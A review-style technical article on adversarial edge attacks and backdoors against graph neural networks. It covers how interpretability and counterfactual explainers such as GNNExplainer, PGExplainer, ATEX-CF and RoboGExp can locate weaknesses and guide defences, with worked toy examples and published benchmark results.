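# Using interpretability methods to find vulnerabilities in graph neural networks and guide defences

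## How graph neural networks work and how altered graphs mislead them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as people, papers or atoms, and the edges that join them. For each node, the GNN computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from the node's own data and its neighbours' representations. Chemists use GNNs to predict how molecules will behave. Other uses include recommendation, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

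Using information from a node's neighbours helps when connected nodes are similar, as papers that cite each other usually share a subject. But it also means that an attacker can change the model's prediction for a node by adding or deleting a few edges, without touching the node's own data. On a social network, a fake friendship takes little effort to create. One line of defence uses interpretability, the study of what a model's predictions depend on. Researchers train a GNN, use an interpretability method to find the structures on which the model is weak, and then harden the model against those weaknesses. It is not yet clear whether this works better than the conventional defence, training on attacked graphs.

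### Message passing

Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges: $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers describing each node. In Cora, a citation graph used in most experiments on this subject, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each row of $X$ has 1,433 entries recording the words in a paper.

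A GNN processes such a graph in layers. In each layer, a node collects its neighbours' representations, combines them with its own, and applies a learned transformation to the result, a process called message passing. After $k$ layers, a node's representation depends on everything within $k$ steps of it. Bahi (2026) emphasises in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the order of the neighbours makes no difference and that all nodes share the same learned weights, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size and shape.

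The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its update rule is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the node representations at layer $l$, one row per node, and $H^{(0)} = X$, the node features. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that the layer learns in training. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix, which gives every node an edge to itself so that its update includes its own representation. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's degree, which is its number of edges, including the self-edge. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

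For a single node $v$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ the same rule reads

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $\tilde{d}_u$ and $\tilde{d}_v$ are the degrees from $\tilde{D}$. The fraction is the weight of one neighbour's message, and it shrinks as either end of the edge gains connections. A node with two neighbours therefore leans heavily on each of them, while a node with two hundred hardly notices one.

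Kipf and Welling used their model for node classification, which means predicting a label for each node of one large graph. On Cora, they gave it the subjects of 20 papers in each of seven classes and had it predict the subjects of others. The unlabelled papers and their links were part of the graph during training, so an attacker who alters the graph before training alters what the model learns. Graph classification instead assigns one label to a whole graph. The model pools the representations of all the nodes, for instance by averaging them, and classifies the result. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, used graph classification to detect fake Twitter accounts. Each user had a separate small graph containing the user, their followers, the accounts they followed, and the links among them.

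### One changed edge, worked by hand

A toy classifier is enough to show the weakness. Suppose a node has a single feature, 0.2, and three neighbours, a, b and c, with features 1, 0.5 and −0.8. The model averages the features of the node and its neighbours and predicts "positive" if the mean exceeds zero. This is one layer of message passing with equal weights and no learned parameters.

| Change to the graph | Values averaged | Mean | Prediction |
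|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 1, 0.5, −0.8 | 0.225 | positive |
| Delete the edge to a | 0.2, 0.5, −0.8 | −0.033 | negative |
| Delete the edge to b | 0.2, 1, −0.8 | 0.133 | positive |
| Delete the edge to c | 0.2, 1, 0.5 | 0.567 | positive |
| Add an edge to d (feature −1.5) | 0.2, 1, 0.5, −0.8, −1.5 | −0.12 | negative |

Only one of the three possible deletions flips the prediction, so an attacker has to know which edge to cut. Adding an edge gives the attacker more options, because any new neighbour with a feature below −0.9 would flip the prediction, and a large graph may contain thousands of such nodes. Additions are also harder to find when looking for weaknesses. A method that only ranks existing edges can list the edge to a, but it will never list the edge to d, which does not exist until the attacker creates it.

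The example also shows why predictions for well-connected nodes are harder to change. If the mean stays at 0.225 but the node has four neighbours, losing one whose feature is 1 no longer flips the prediction. With six neighbours, gaining one whose feature is −1.5 no longer flips it either.

A real GCN adds learned weights, nonlinearities and usually a second layer. With two layers, the target's prediction also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, so an attacker can change it by adding or removing an edge that does not touch the target.

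### Attack types, budgets and what the attacker knows

An attacker can change a graph's edges or nodes, which is called a structural perturbation, or alter the node features. A budget, written $\Delta$, limits the number of changes in either case, because the problem would be trivial without a limit.

In an evasion attack the model has finished training and the attacker alters its input. With the weights $\theta$ fixed, the attacker looks for the altered adjacency matrix $A'$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible within the budget:

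$$\max_{A'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the trained model, $y$ the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that rises as the model's probability for the correct label falls. The sum counts each added or deleted edge once. Trying every possible attack is infeasible beyond the smallest budgets. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are that many attacks with a budget of one edge change and nearly seven trillion with a budget of two.

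In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, so the model learns from the altered graph. The objective has the same form, except that $\theta$ is no longer fixed and now stands for the weights produced by training on $A'$. Training is itself an optimisation nested inside the attacker's, so in principle the attacker must retrain the model to evaluate each candidate change.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's parameters and the labels, and a black-box attacker as one who has neither. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, to plan the attack.

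### Nettack and Metattack

The two attacks used as benchmarks in later work are both grey-box. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which tries to make a model misclassify one chosen node. At each step, Nettack scores every permitted change by how far it would push a simplified surrogate GCN towards a wrong class for that node, then makes the highest-scoring change. It continues until it reaches the limit on changes, and rejects any that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution.

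On Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly when trained on the clean graph and 1% when trained on the graph Nettack had altered. Adding random edges from the targets to nodes of other classes lowered accuracy to 61%. Zügner and colleagues set the attacker's budget at the target's degree plus two, so the 1% figure is for an attacker who could remove all of the target's edges and add two new ones. When the attacker could manipulate only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, accuracy was 67%.

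Metattack has the broader aim of lowering accuracy over the whole graph by poisoning it. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat the adjacency matrix as a training setting to tune. Metattack scores each entry of that matrix by how changing it would affect the attacker's loss after training, adds or deletes the edge with the highest score, then recomputes the scores. With changes amounting to 5% of the edges, it raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on a graph of American political blogs. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the GCN became less accurate than a classifier that ignored the edges.

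Zügner and Günnemann also found that weights learned from the clean graph worked almost as well on a heavily poisoned one, while weights learned from the poisoned graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even after the clean graph was restored. The damage was in the weights, so a defender who inspects only the edges at prediction time may miss it. About 80% of Metattack's changes were added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. Yet a baseline that randomly added edges between classes and deleted edges within them raised the error only to 18.0%, even though it had all the true labels. Zügner and Günnemann could not explain why the edges Metattack chose did so much more harm, but noted that an answer could help to detect or defend against such attacks.

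### How vulnerable the models are under a fair test

Attacks did less damage in later measurements than in the first ones, but the results are still worrying. Ngo and colleagues reran seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments, tuning the attacked models properly and targeting only correctly classified nodes. On Cora, a single edge change by Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets in evasion and 33.5% in poisoning. A simple baseline that chose edges from node degrees and features, without using a model, reached 13.2% in evasion. With five changes, the attacks reached about 70% on Cora and Citeseer.

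How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on which nodes the experimenter targets. Most papers use Nettack's rule for selecting targets, which ignores degree. Ngo and colleagues found that attacks on high-degree nodes succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even with no defence in place. They conclude that evaluations which ignore degree overstate the fragility of GNNs. The toy example also suggests that high-degree nodes are harder to attack. Nettack's reported success on such nodes was near total, but this is consistent with the lower rates because its attack budget grew with the degree.

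The harm done by altering a graph also depends on the kind of graph. Citation graphs are homophilous, meaning that edges mostly join nodes of the same class. A single change did more harm on graphs where edges often join different classes, with an average misclassification rate of 34.0% against 27.8% on homophilous graphs. By five changes, the rate was higher on homophilous graphs.

Having many edges makes a node hard to mislead, but it also makes the node useful for misleading others when an attacker can alter features across the whole graph. For a simplified GCN, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) proved in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* that the most damaging attack within a fixed budget of feature changes makes larger changes to nodes with more edges.

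### Backdoors

A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants a small pattern of nodes and edges, called the trigger, in some of the training graphs and gives those graphs a label they choose. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. After training, it is likely to give the label to any graph into which the attacker inserts the trigger, while graphs without the trigger get their usual predictions.

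In Zhang and colleagues' fake-account experiment, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 90% of the test graphs from other classes that carried the trigger. Its accuracy on clean graphs fell by only 0.03, so a defender who checked the model on clean data would have noticed little wrong. The trigger was fairly large, at 30% of the average graph's nodes, or about 19 accounts.

### A loop of training, explaining, hardening and testing

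This defence is a loop. A defender trains a GNN as usual, then applies an explainer, a method that scores the edges, nodes or features a prediction depends on. The defender uses the scores to find likely weaknesses and hardens the model there, for instance by deleting suspect edges, changing the architecture, or adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to raise the model's loss. The defender then attacks the hardened model, preferably with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and works on the attacks that still succeed in the next round. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) uses a similar method. It trains a GNN, scores how fragile each edge is, deletes the most fragile edges and uses the pruned graph as the new input, but it computes the scores by comparing the input graph with the geometry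 of the model's representations, without a standard explainer.

The loop's findings depend on what the explainer can score. Influential existing edges, like the one to node a in the toy example, are the easiest to find. But a prediction can depend on an edge for good reasons, so influence alone doesn't show that an edge is malicious. A defender who deleted the edge to node a because the prediction depended on it would make the change the attacker wanted.

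Finding harmful missing edges, like the one to d, requires a method that considers adding edges. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about counterfactual explanations, which look for a smallest change to the input that would change the prediction. Most such methods only delete edges, so they show which existing relations a prediction depends on. A method that also adds edges can find absent relations that would have changed the prediction.

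A planted trigger is, in theory, a more promising target for an explainer. If a backdoored model assigns its label because of the trigger, an explainer that works correctly should return all or much of the trigger as the basis for the prediction.

The weakness may also lie in the model itself. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, look for it in a GNN's architecture, its capacity and individual neurons that react strongly to small perturbations. The benchmark of Ngo and colleagues gives some reason to suspect the architecture. Poisoning by Nettack misled GraphSAGE, a GNN with a different rule for combining neighbours, on 48% of targets, compared with 53% to 57% for the other undefended designs, averaged over three citation graphs and five attack budgets. Deleting edges would not repair a fault in the model, so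 the defender would have to change the model.

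## How explanation methods locate the edges and nodes that matter

An explainer needs the trained GNN, the graph and the prediction to be explained. It scores the edges, and the highest-scoring ones make up the explanatory subgraph. Most explainers rank evidence already in the graph, which can differ a lot from the ranking a defender needs, of which changes would break the prediction.

### Saliency and Integrated Gradients

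The simplest explainer, saliency, measures how quickly the model's score for its predicted class changes when one input changes slightly. On a graph, the inputs include the entries of the adjacency matrix $A$, so the saliency of the edge between $u$ and $v$ is the derivative $\partial s/\partial A_{uv}$, where $s$ is the score. Saliency takes very little compute because one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the derivatives for all edges.

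The difficulty is that an edge either exists or doesn't, so it cannot change slightly. The toy classifier predicts "positive" because the mean over the node and its neighbours a, b and c is 0.225. If each edge has a weight that can vary continuously, the derivative of the mean with respect to the weight of the edge to neighbour $u$ is $(x_u - 0.225)/4$, where $x_u$ is the neighbour's feature. This derivative is 0.194 for a, whose feature is 1, but deleting the edge to a lowers the mean by 0.258.

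In a real network the errors can be much worse. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) warn in *GNNExplainer* that with discrete inputs, such as an adjacency matrix, a gradient can be very large but only over a very small interval. A gradient can also saturate, meaning it is close to zero at the input's actual value even though removing the input would change the prediction.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, reduces the saturation problem by adding up gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline $A^0$, often a graph with no edges, and the method moves from the baseline to the real graph in small steps:

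$$\text{IG}_{uv} = (A_{uv} - A^0_{uv}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(A^0 + t\,(A - A^0)\big)}{\partial A_{uv}}\, dt$$

The resulting scores sum to the model's score on the real graph minus its score on the baseline. Each step requires one backward pass, and users typically take tens or hundreds of steps. In the toy example, the mean without any neighbours is 0.2, so the three edges' scores sum to 0.025.

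| Edge | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Change in the mean if the edge is deleted (a, b, c) or added (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| to a | 0.194 | 0.363 | −0.258 |
| to b | 0.069 | 0.132 | −0.092 |
| to c | −0.256 | −0.469 | +0.342 |
| to d (absent) | −0.431 | 0 | −0.345 |

Saliency gives a score even to the missing edge to d, whose feature is −1.5, because the derivative exists for every entry of the adjacency matrix. Integrated Gradients gives this edge a score of zero because it is absent from both the baseline and the real graph. A nonzero score would require a baseline that includes the edge.

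### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that is enough, on its own, to produce the prediction. For a node $v$, it takes the trained model and $v$'s computation graph, which is the part of the graph that can influence $v$ through message passing. It returns a subgraph $G_S$ and a short list of important features. Ying and colleagues define the best subgraph as the one that shares the most information with the prediction $Y$:

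$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $X_S$ holds the features of the nodes in the subgraph. The first term is constant because the model is fixed, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. Trying them all is hopeless, since a graph with only 30 edges has more than a billion subgraphs. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and tunes the weights by gradient descent. With its penalties written out, the practical objective is

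$$\min_{M}\; -\log P_\theta\big(\hat{y} \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X_c\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk}) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j,k} H\big(\sigma(M_{jk})\big)$$

Here $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and features of the computation graph, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, $\sigma$ maps each entry of $M$ to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The first term is small when the masked graph still yields the original prediction. The second is the size penalty, which grows with each edge the mask keeps. Without it, the mask could keep edges that contribute nothing. The third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and thresholding then removes the low ones.

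In the toy example, suppose the probability of "positive" rises with the mean. The best mask then keeps only the edge to a, which raises the mean to 0.6. The edge to b also supports the prediction, but keeping it would lower the mean to 0.567. The explanation therefore gives sufficient evidence for the prediction, but not a full list of the edges that support it.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on synthetic graphs where they knew the correct explanation. In BA-Shapes, for instance, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and labelled each node by its position in a house, so a good explanation should consist of the house's edges. GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than rankings based on gradients or a model's attention weights. On MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, it picked out the NH₂ and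 NO₂ groups that chemists already knew to be mutagenic.

The main drawback is that every prediction needs its own optimisation. The running time of each optimisation grows as $T|E|$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph.

### PGExplainer, GraphMask and SubgraphX

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, avoid this repeated optimisation by training one small neural network to predict the masks. For each edge, their PGExplainer takes the GNN's representations of the two endpoints, along with that of the target node if the task is node classification, and outputs a score $\omega_{ij}$. During training it converts the scores into random edge weights:

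$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

A low temperature $\tau$ pushes the weights close to 0 or 1, so the result resembles a real subgraph, but the formula stays smooth enough for gradient descent. Training rewards scores whose sampled subgraphs reproduce the GNN's original predictions and, like GNNExplainer, penalises large subgraphs.

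Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new prediction in a single pass over the edges, and Luo and colleagues measured it running up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer. It was also up to 24.7% more accurate at finding the planted patterns in graph classification. In one MUTAG molecule, GNNExplainer returned carbon rings, which are common in both classes, and only part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer returned both NO₂ groups. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes that PGExplainer explains only the graph's structure, whereas GNNExplainer also selects features.

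GraphMask also trains a network to predict masks, but it predicts a separate mask for each layer of the GNN, showing which messages the model needs at that layer. It replaces each dropped message with a learned constant vector. Like PGExplainer, it is trained once, and each explanation then takes little compute.

SubgraphX scores whole subgraphs instead of single edges. This helps when edges matter only in combination, such as when a prediction depends on a closed cycle. SubgraphX starts from the full graph and removes nodes one at a time, using Monte Carlo tree search to spend more effort on branches that have looked promising so far. It rates each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, the average change in the model's score when the candidate joins a random selection of the surrounding nodes. The output is a connected subgraph. Each rating takes many runs of the GNN, so SubgraphX is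 usually far slower than a trained mask predictor.

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask and SubgraphX all explain a prediction by selecting part of the existing graph, as *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) points out.

### Fidelity and its flaw

Real graphs rarely come with a known correct explanation, so researchers usually judge explainers by fidelity. There are two tests. One removes the explanatory subgraph and checks whether the prediction changes, and the other keeps only that subgraph and checks whether the prediction survives. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, write them as averages over a set of test nodes $V_T$:

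$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{|V_T|}\sum_{v \in V_T}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(v, G) = l_v] - \mathbb{1}[f(v, G \setminus G_S) = l_v]\Big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{|V_T|}\sum_{v \in V_T}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(v, G) = l_v] - \mathbb{1}[f(v, G_S) = l_v]\Big)$$

Here $l_v$ is the label of node $v$, $G \setminus G_S$ is the graph without the explanation's edges, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A good explanation has a Fidelity⁺ near 1 and a Fidelity⁻ near 0. Other papers measure the drop in the predicted probability and call it "fidelity", so figures from different papers are often not comparable. In the toy example, the edge to a scores perfectly on both measures, because deleting it flips the prediction and keeping only that edge preserves the prediction.

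Both tests have the known flaw of running the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on. For example, deleting the bonds of a nitro group leaves disconnected atoms beside the molecule, which never happens in a dataset of real molecules. If the prediction then changes, the model may have relied on the nitro group, or it may just behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Villia and colleagues similarly note that counterfactual methods based on masking often produce explanations outside the distribution of the data.

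Planted patterns such as the houses avoid this problem, but a model may reach the right label without using them, as Zhang and colleagues warn in their *ATEX-CF* paper, drawing on earlier work by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer. An explainer that correctly showed that the model hadn't used the pattern would score poorly.

### Why importance differs from vulnerability

An edge is important if the current prediction depends on it. A prediction is vulnerable if some change within the attacker's budget would make it wrong, and that change may involve an unimportant edge or one that does not exist yet. In the toy example, a deletion test ranks the edge to a as the strongest support for the prediction, but adding the edge to d does more harm than deleting the edge to a (0.345 against 0.258). A mask over existing edges cannot score that addition.

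Luo and colleagues caution that PGExplainer could help attackers, because disturbing the subgraphs it extracts changes predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack by deleting up to five edges, in the order of importance given by GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, and recording how often a GCN's prediction changed. They compared the results with those of Nettack, which could also add edges, and two counterfactual methods: CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, and their own ATEX-CF, which both adds and deletes them.

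| Graph | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | CF-GNNExplainer | Nettack | ATEX-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic) | 65% | 73% | 64% | 64% | 83% |
| Tree-Cycles (synthetic) | 53% | 41% | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| Loan-Decision (synthetic) | 16% | 10% | 45% | 34% | 68% |
| Cora | 22% | 14% | 49% | 53% | 72% |
| Chameleon | 1% | 1% | 39% | 51% | 84% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 33% | 26% | 45% | 86% | 90% |

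On BA-Shapes, where the labels depend on the planted house-shaped motifs, deleting the important edges worked at least as well as Nettack. On the three real graphs it worked much worse, and on Chameleon, where most edges join nodes of different classes, it almost never changed a prediction.

Nettack's ability to add edges explains only part of the gap. CF-GNNExplainer, like GNNExplainer, could only delete edges, yet it flipped more than twice as many predictions on Cora. On Chameleon it flipped 39%, compared with 1% for GNNExplainer. Ranking existing edges by importance was therefore a poor way to choose which ones to cut. A defender looking for weaknesses does better with a method that searches directly for edits that change the prediction.

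### Counterfactual explanations by deletion

CF-GNNExplainer, from 2022, learns a mask much as GNNExplainer does, but with the opposite aim. It looks for the fewest edge deletions that change the model's prediction and returns the deleted edges as the explanation. Like GNNExplainer, it runs a new optimisation for each prediction, which took about 10 seconds per node on Cora in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

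Sometimes deleting edges cannot change a model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loan model that approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting connections can only take her further from approval, but adding one would get her approved.

They also prove a more general result for a simplified model in which a node's score is a bias plus the sum of its neighbours' contributions, and the prediction holds as long as the score is positive. If every neighbour supports the prediction, and the bias plus the smallest contribution is above zero, then no set of deletions that leaves at least one neighbour can flip the prediction. If the score is $s$ and each new edge to a suitable node of another class lowers it by at least $\gamma$, then $\lceil s/\gamma \rceil$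 additions are enough to flip it. For example, with a bias of zero and three neighbours that contribute 1 each, deleting two neighbours leaves a score of 1, but instead adding two edges that each subtract 2 lowers the score from 3 to −1. The proof does not account for how a GCN rescales messages by degree, so it shows why additions can have an advantage but not how often they do.

Zhang and colleagues ran CF-GNNExplainer on 280 Cora nodes that a two-layer GCN had classified correctly, and it found no counterfactual for 226 of them (81%). This failure rate is hard to generalise, because the same method flipped 49% of predictions in their main Cora experiment, and Villia and colleagues found a counterfactual for every Cora node they tested. The two groups trained their own models and chose their own test nodes, and these choices evidently affect the failure rate a great deal.

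CF-GNNExplainer also failed to produce usable results on graph attention networks and graph transformers, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. The weights of a node's neighbours must sum to 1, so each of $N$ similar neighbours gets about $1/N$. The gradient that tunes the mask shrinks in the same proportion, which leaves little signal to learn from when a node has many edges.

### ATEX-CF

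ATEX-CF considers both deletions and additions. The obstacle to including additions is the huge number of possible edges, and Zhang and colleagues get round it by letting an attack propose candidates. GOttack, an attack from 2025, looks for nodes whose position in the local structure makes them likely to mislead the model when joined to the target. ATEX-CF takes its candidate additions from GOttack and its candidate deletions from the target's neighbourhood, then searches this short list $\mathcal{S}$ for the change $\Delta A$ that minimises

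$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta A) = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{plau}}$$

The first term pushes the model away from its original prediction and drops to zero once the prediction flips. The second counts the changed edges. The third penalises implausible changes, measured by how much each node's degree and the links among its neighbours change. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the relative importance of the terms.

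ATEX-CF gives each candidate edge a value between −1 and 1. It adds the edge if the value is above 0.5, deletes it if the value is below −0.5, and otherwise makes no change. It keeps only the strongest changes that fit the budget. After the optimisation, it tries undoing the changes one by one, starting with the least important, and discards any that are not needed to flip the prediction.

With a limit of five changes, ATEX-CF flipped the most GCN predictions on five of the six graphs. On the sixth, Tree-Cycles, C2Explainer flipped 74% to ATEX-CF's 58%, but used more than twice as many changes. On the largest graph, ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers, ATEX-CF flipped 90% of the predictions. Its successful explanations used 1.2 to 1.6 changes on average, while Nettack and GOttack always used all five. ATEX-CF was much slower than PGExplainer, taking about 7 seconds per node on Cora and 135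 seconds on Chameleon, compared with 0.04 and 1.8 seconds.

Two further experiments on Cora tested how much the attack contributes. When Zhang and colleagues penalised additions so heavily that none were used, the flip rate fell from 69% with GOttack's candidates to 43%. Allowing additions but picking the candidates at random gave 46%, so additions alone hardly helped. Candidates from Nettack gave 67%. The gain therefore came from having an attack choose the candidates, and it made little difference which of the two attacks did so.

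The plausibility results deserve more caution. ATEX-CF had the best average rank, but the score uses the same measures of degree and local structure that ATEX-CF optimises and most of its rivals do not. The measures also do not take the subject matter into account. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a change can pass them and still be impossible, such as a citation to a paper that did not yet exist.

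### No consistent winner among counterfactual explainers

Researchers who propose a new explainer usually choose their own baselines and metrics, so independent comparisons are valuable. In September 2026, Villia and colleagues published one focused on methods that can both add and delete edges. For graph classification, they used four synthetic datasets and three real ones: BBBP, which contains molecules, and Graph-Twitter and Graph-SST5, which represent sentences as graphs of words. They also included CF², which only deletes edges, and an exhaustive search that tries every combination of up to two deletions and two additions until the prediction flips or time runs out. The table gives the range over the three real datasets.

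| Method | Graphs with a counterfactual | Average changes | Training time on Graph-SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² (deletions only) | 1–22% | 1.6–2.2 | 57 minutes |
| RSGG-CE | 34–45% | 4.7–8.7 | 14 seconds |
| GIST | 38–80% | 26–32 | 6.7 hours |
| D4Explainer | 82–90% | 8.2–10.5 | 31 hours |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 17–18 | 64 minutes |
| Exhaustive search | 44–65% | 1.4–1.6 | none |

No method did best on every measure. GCFExplainer always found a counterfactual, but it made 17 or 18 changes to graphs that average only 19 to 25 edges, which amounts to replacing most of the graph. D4Explainer also had high coverage, but it was by far the slowest to train. RSGG-CE was very fast, but it found no counterfactual for more than half of the real graphs.

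The exhaustive search results may be the most informative for finding weaknesses. Around half of the predictions could be flipped with one or two changes, but several of the sophisticated methods needed many more. A defender learns little from a large counterfactual about an attacker who can make only a few changes. However, exhaustive search does not scale. It took 43 to 59 seconds per graph on the real datasets, even though the graphs were tiny.

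In the synthetic datasets, each graph's label depended only on its planted pattern, so a useful explanation should concentrate on that pattern. But only about 26% to 32% of the changes made by RSGG-CE and GIST touched it. CF² did best, at 59% to 97%.

On node classification, Villia and colleagues tested only CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and D4Explainer. CF-GNNExplainer, the simplest of the three, found counterfactuals for all the nodes tested in Cora and PubMed, another citation graph, with fewer than three deletions on average. But many of those deletions were unnecessary. On Cora, 93% of the smaller subsets of an explanation's deletions also changed the prediction. The comparison did not include ATEX-CF, so the results for that method still come from its developers' own experiments.

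### Robust counterfactual witnesses

A small change elsewhere in the graph can alter an explanation without altering the prediction, which makes the explanation a shaky basis for a defence. Qiu and colleagues therefore define an explanation that has to survive such changes. Suppose the model gives node $v$ the label $l$ on graph $G$. A subgraph $G_w$ is a $k$-robust counterfactual witness if it meets three conditions:

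1. The model still gives $v$ the label $l$ when the input is $G_w$ alone.
2. The model gives $v$ a different label when the input is $G$ without the edges of $G_w$.
3. The prediction for $v$ and both of these conditions still hold after any combination of up to $k$ edge additions and deletions outside $G_w$.

As long as the witness stays intact, no $k$ changes elsewhere can flip the prediction. In the toy example, the edge to a meets the first two conditions but fails the third even for $k = 1$, because adding the edge to d flips the prediction while the edge to a remains.

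A defender can use a witness to decide which edges to protect. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a computer network where an attacker launches decoy attacks to hide the real target. The decoys change from one attack to the next, but the witness contains the files and processes that the real attack has to pass through. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can modify the witness itself. By the second condition, deleting all of the witness's edges changes the label, so such an attacker could also use the witness to choose which edges to delete.

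Checking the first two conditions takes only two more runs of the model for each node. The third is hard to check because the number of possible combinations of changes grows very quickly with $k$. Qiu and colleagues prove that verifying a witness is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. Their proof uses the problem of choosing $k$ new links to raise a web page's PageRank score as far as possible, which was already known to be hard. Generating a witness is co-NP-hard in general.

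APPNP, a type of GNN that spreads information between nodes using a version of PageRank, is an exception. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for APPNP if the attacker has a fixed limit on edge changes at each node as well as the overall limit $k$.

For other models, Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, RoboGExp, builds the witness from a small subgraph. It finds the changes outside the witness that are most likely to flip the prediction, adds those node pairs to the witness so that they no longer count as outside, then checks the result and repeats if necessary. They tested it on 20 nodes of Citeseer with $k = 20$, using a three-layer GCN. After the graph changed, RoboGExp's explanations differed from the originals by 0.32 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.68 for CF² and 0.72 for CF-GNNExplainer. Its Fidelity⁺ was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for CF² and 0.65 for CF-GNNExplainer.

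A true witness would have a Fidelity⁺ of exactly 1. RoboGExp scored lower because some nodes had no witness smaller than the whole graph. The changes in the experiment were mostly deletions, whereas attacks in the literature rely mainly on additions. The definition covers both, but the measured stability may not hold for additions.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Finding a counterfactual explanation and finding an evasion attack are nearly the same optimisation problem. Both involve searching for a small change to the input that changes a fixed model's output, which is why ATEX-CF can take its candidate changes from an attack.

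Zhang and colleagues go further and propose that the edges added by a successful attack closely resemble the counterfactual explanation of the original graph. They attacked 280 Cora nodes with GOttack, which succeeded on 225, and compared the attack's edges with GNNExplainer's explanation of each prediction after the attack. The similarity between numerical summaries of the two subgraphs was 0.80 when the attack succeeded and 0.39 when it failed. This evidence is indirect because the attack's edges were already in the graph when GNNExplainer ran. It suggests that an explainer can pick up malicious edges that have changed a prediction, but it is not evidence that a defender could have foreseen those edges by explaining the clean graph.

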